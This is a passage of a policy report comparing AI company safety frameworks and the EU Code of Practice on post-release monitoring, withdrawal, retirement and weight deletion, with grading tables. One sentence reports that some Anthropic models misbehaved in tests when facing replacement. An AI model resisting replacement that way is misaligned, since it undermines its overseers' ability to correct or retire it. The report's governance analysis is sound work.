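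The first formal requests for information followed within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more plausible, since 29 August was a Saturday. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

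In September, the Commission linked formal requests to the summer's incidents, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German news site Heise. A spokesperson said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building secure test environments to avoid relying on the companies' own results. It declined to name the model versions concerned. In late November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

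No fine or forced recall of a general-purpose model appears to have followed by early December, but the requests are the first sign that the regulator will check whether providers monitor their models. The AI Office does not rely only on providers for information. People who work for or with a provider can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider. But the general complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties of model providers, as Help Net Security points out. A member of the public who sees a model behave dangerously would have to tell the provider or use the incident-reporting routes that signatories of the Code must make easier to use.

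### Grades for the stage after release

Anthropic's grade is based on its Risk Reports, which require regular analysis and lead to decisions by its leadership. Google's grade would be higher if the company had to update a safety case when monitoring undermined that case. The Frontier Governance Framework is graded "covered", even though it often says "may", because OpenAI commits to reassessing the risk and updating its report when the old justification fails.

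| Document | Regular review of released models | Response to a change or incident | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Risk Report every three to six months | Separate analysis only for a significantly more capable model; no duty to report incidents to authorities | Covered for regular review, otherwise mentioned |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | No fixed interval | New review if a change in use makes the earlier reports unsuitable | Covered for such changes, otherwise mentioned |
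| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Decision every six months on updating the report | Risk assessment and updated report; incident response plan | Covered |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Yearly review of the framework; periodic assessment of misalignment risk for some models | Full assessment of a later version if its new capabilities undermine the earlier case; safety cases "may" change | Covered for later versions, otherwise mentioned |
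| The Code | Updated report every six months for the most capable models; framework review every 12 months | Full assessment before a material deliberate change reaches the market; incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Covered |

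## Withdrawal, retirement and deletion

A developer may take a model out of service because a better one replaced it or because it proved dangerous. In either case, the weights can stay on the developer's servers for years, and staff may keep using the model. None of the company frameworks has a rule for this period, while the Code has several that end at different times.

### When the Code's duties end

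Suppose Company A releases a model on 1 March 2027, stops offering it on 1 March 2029, and securely deletes the weights on 1 March 2033.

| Duty under the Code | What ends it | Date for Company A |
|---|---|---|
| Post-market monitoring | The provider stops offering the model | 1 March 2029 |
| Security of the weights | Publication or secure deletion of the weights | 1 March 2033, unless an exemption applies sooner |
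| Keeping incident records | At least five years | For an incident recorded on 1 June 2028, no earlier than 1 June 2033 |
| Keeping model documentation | Ten years after the model goes on the market | 1 March 2037 |
| Safety mitigations and incident tracking | The end of the "entire model lifecycle" | Unclear |

The transparency chapter of the AI Office's Code requires providers to keep earlier versions of a model's documentation for ten years, and the safety chapter sets the same period for records of evaluations and safeguards. Because the period starts at release, the records of a model retired after nine years on the market are guaranteed for only one more year. If Company A kept the weights until 2040, its duty to keep the documents explaining what the model could do would end before then.

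The European Commission treats later versions of a model as the same model, so a provider could argue that the record-keeping period always runs from the first release. Records for a version released in 2035 would then be guaranteed for two years.

The last row of the table has no date because the Commission's guidelines define only the start of the lifecycle. The lifecycle plausibly lasts at least as long as the provider keeps working with the weights.

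### A model that has left the market

Once Company A has retired its model, its main remaining duty is to protect the stored weights. This duty can end before the weights are deleted, because the AI Office exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of a model that anyone can download. Most retired models will probably qualify eventually.

The exemption makes sense as far as theft is concerned, since a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than one available for free. But the Code does not specify whether to compare the models overall or risk by risk. A new open model might be better than Company A's at coding and general reasoning, but worse at planning laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. If the comparison is overall, Company A could stop protecting its weights even though their theft would still add to the risk of a biological attack. Comparing risk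 by risk fits the purpose of the security commitment better, and the Code's rule on similarly safe models already does this.

The security duty also ends when the weights become publicly available for download, and the wording does not require the provider to have published them. If a thief posted Company A's weights online, Company A would no longer have to protect them. It would still have to report the theft if it met the Act's definition of a serious incident.

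If staff keep using the retired model, Measure 4.2 still requires the risks of that use to be acceptable. The AI Act's research exclusion covers only the time before a model goes on the market, so Company A could not rely on it. The law therefore covers internal use of a retired model more clearly than internal use of a newly trained one, even though the new model is likely to be more dangerous.

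However, the Code sets no date for reviewing the retired model again, because the six-monthly updates concern only models on the market. If Company A gave the model powerful new tools for internal research, it might have to update the Model Report, since that duty depends on whether the case for acceptable risk still holds. Company A would have no post-market monitoring to help it notice that the case no longer held.

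### Withdrawal and recall

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a provider whose model poses unacceptable risk must act before going further, such as by restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it. The Commission can also request any of these actions under the AI Act.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems rather than models. Withdrawal prevents a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall aims to get a system back from the organisations that use it, take it out of service or disable it. The difference is small for a model that runs only on Company A's servers, because Company A can refuse new customers and cut off existing ones at the same time.

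Neither action has to be permanent. Company A could withdraw a model, strengthen its safeguards, repeat the assessment and offer it again. When a company retires a model whose risks are acceptable, the Code does not require it to make a safety decision or to give advance notice to the companies that have built products on the model.

### What the company frameworks contain

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy does not mention retiring, deleting or rolling back a model. Its Risk Reports cover the models that are public on the coverage date, so a model that Anthropic retires the day before can be left out. If Anthropic kept using that model internally, the report would rarely cover it unless the use was large-scale, fully autonomous research, because a model that has already been in a report is unlikely to count as significantly riskier than earlier ones.

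The policy's rule on changes to safeguards might also require Anthropic to disclose weaker security for old weights. Another clause applies if Anthropic considers industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other developers. The Risk Report must then discuss the benefits, "if any, of continuing to maintain our existing models". This clause comes closest to addressing whether a model should stay in service. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report.

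Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could withdraw a model quickly, but the framework doesn't require it to do so in response to any finding. The Safety Advisory Group can handle an urgent risk through a fast track, and the board can reverse a decision to release. If there is reasonable evidence that safeguards are failing, OpenAI checks the information and reviews whether the safeguards suffice. The framework uses the word "rollback" once, in its appendix on security controls, where it refers to undoing changes to systems, applications and infrastructure.

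OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework recognises that a stored model can be dangerous, since it defines systemic risk as including severe harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the company's most advanced models. This wording closely follows California's Senate Bill 53. The framework's risk processes apply to models that OpenAI "has deployed externally", which literally includes models it has since retired, though nothing else in the text suggests that OpenAI intended this. The security section calls for encryption, monitoring and access controls for unreleased weights but doesn't mention deletion.

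Google's framework has no provision for retiring, rolling back or deleting a model, although Google claims to monitor models throughout their lifecycle. The framework's rules on responding to incidents do not mention taking the model down.

The planned revision of the Preparedness Framework could add rules for the end of a model's life, though OpenAI's November post gives little sign of this.

### Retirement notices and preserved weights

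Developers have practices for retiring models, but they set them outside their safety frameworks. Companies that sell access to their models usually announce a shutdown date in advance so that customers can test a replacement. These notices cover the end of access but not what will happen to the weights.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, users' attachment to particular ones, and the possibility that the models have interests that matter morally. It also cited safety, because some of its models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

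A developer cannot both preserve a model's weights and delete them to end the risk of theft. If Anthropic keeps its promise to preserve weights, the Code's security duty for those models will end only if the weights become public or the models become exempt because a more capable open model exists. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not include this promise. The third-party review that Anthropic commissions roughly once a year covers the policy's main procedural commitments, so it would not necessarily check whether old weights still exist or how well Anthropic protects them.

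### Published weights cannot be recalled

A provider can recall a hosted model because every request passes through its servers. Once a provider publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them has a complete copy that runs without any connection to the provider. The provider can take the file off its own page, but others can upload it elsewhere, share it privately, or convert it into a slightly different format that a search for the original file will miss.

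Changing the licence would mainly affect people who intend to obey it. Company A could publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Google also warns that releasing weights may let people remove safeguards trained into the model or deployed with it. The only responses in Measure 4.2 still open to the provider are those that limit further distribution or help society cope with the harm.

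The AI Office in effect treats publishing a model's weights as irreversible for security purposes, since the duty to protect them ends at that point. A provider could remove the weights from its download page and argue that monitoring is over, even though thousands of copies are still running. It would be more sensible for the provider to treat such a model as still in use and at least look for reports of serious incidents.

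OpenAI's Preparedness Framework suggests fine-tuning a model during evaluation if OpenAI plans to publish the weights, because attackers could fine-tune the published model. The framework does not describe releasing the weights as irreversible.

Google allows a model that has reached a capability level to have less security than the company recommends if the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. This exception applies only to the security condition, so Google must still find the remaining risk acceptable before an external release. In that assessment, it can take into account the chance that someone will deactivate the safeguards. If the weights are published, a determined attacker could almost certainly do so, so Google would have to show that the model is acceptable without most of its safeguards.

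An open release can also end the Code's security duty for every less capable model in storage, whichever company owns it. It may loosen the safeguards on future models as well, because Google and OpenAI can both take other developers' weaker protections into account. Since nobody can undo the release, these effects may be permanent too.

### How much risk retirement carries

There is a reasonable case for leaving retirement out of a safety framework. A model that isn't running can't answer a dangerous question or attack a computer, and it leaves no toxic waste, unlike a chemical plant. Its replacement is usually more capable and deserves more attention. Retiring old models also saves effort. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute, a good reason to keep no more models in service than necessary.

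This case is convincing for a model that nobody depends on and whose weights the developer has deleted. It is weaker for weights that stay in storage, because a thief can run the model without the safeguards it had in service. Developers also tend to lose interest in guarding a product once it stops earning money, and the staff who know where all the copies are may leave.

A different risk is that customers may have to switch to a model they haven't tested. Suppose a hospital uses Company A's model to sort incoming messages by urgency. If Company A withdraws the model and the hospital switches to a successor overnight, the successor may rank some messages differently, and nobody will have tested it on the hospital's own cases. Several months' notice would reduce this risk, but a safety recall might allow only a few hours. A developer can prepare for that by naming a fallback model in advance.

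Developers may also depend on the retired model themselves. If Company A uses an old model to monitor the reasoning of a new one, shutting down the old model removes a safeguard from the new one. Deletion can destroy evidence. If an incident from 2028 comes to light in 2034, after Company A has deleted the model involved, the company can consult its records but cannot rerun the model to find out why it behaved as it did.

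### Decommissioning in the reference documents

Phase 16 of IEC 61508 deals with this kind of dependence. As with a modification, the organisation must analyse the impact on the functional safety of the machine and adjacent equipment before it can authorise the work. If the blade machine's interlock also protects the conveyor next to it, the analysis should show this before anyone removes the circuit. The interlock also has to stay in place until the motor can no longer start.

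The Code rightly requires protection of the weights to continue until they are deleted, but it has no equivalent of the impact analysis. For most models, a short analysis would probably be enough. It would cover which customers and internal safeguards still use the model, who holds copies, and whether an open investigation needs the weights.

ISO/IEC 5338 has both a retirement phase and a disposal process. Disposal can include storing what remains as well as destroying it, so the standard allows an organisation to keep the weights if it plans for this. In the NIST framework, Govern 1.7 calls for procedures to decommission and phase out AI systems safely, without increasing risk. Manage 2.4 calls for organisations to assign responsibility for replacing or deactivating systems that behave in ways inconsistent with their intended use. A company that followed both provisions would have one plan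 for routine retirement and another for emergencies. The Code requires a similar plan only for emergencies, and only in outline.

### Grades for the end of a model's life

| Document | What it contains on the end of a model's life | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | No rule on retirement or deletion; in some cases a discussion of the benefits of maintaining existing models | Absent |
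| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | No rule; the board can reverse a release decision | Absent |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Storage as a source of risk; security for unreleased weights | Mentioned |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | No rule; a general claim to cover the entire lifecycle | Absent |
| The Code | Withdrawal or recall if risks are unacceptable; security until publication or deletion; retention of records | Covered for withdrawal over unacceptable risk, otherwise mentioned |

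Google's grade would rise to "mentioned" if a general reference to the lifecycle counted as naming this stage. Anthropic's could also rise if discussing whether to maintain a model were taken to imply the option of retiring it.
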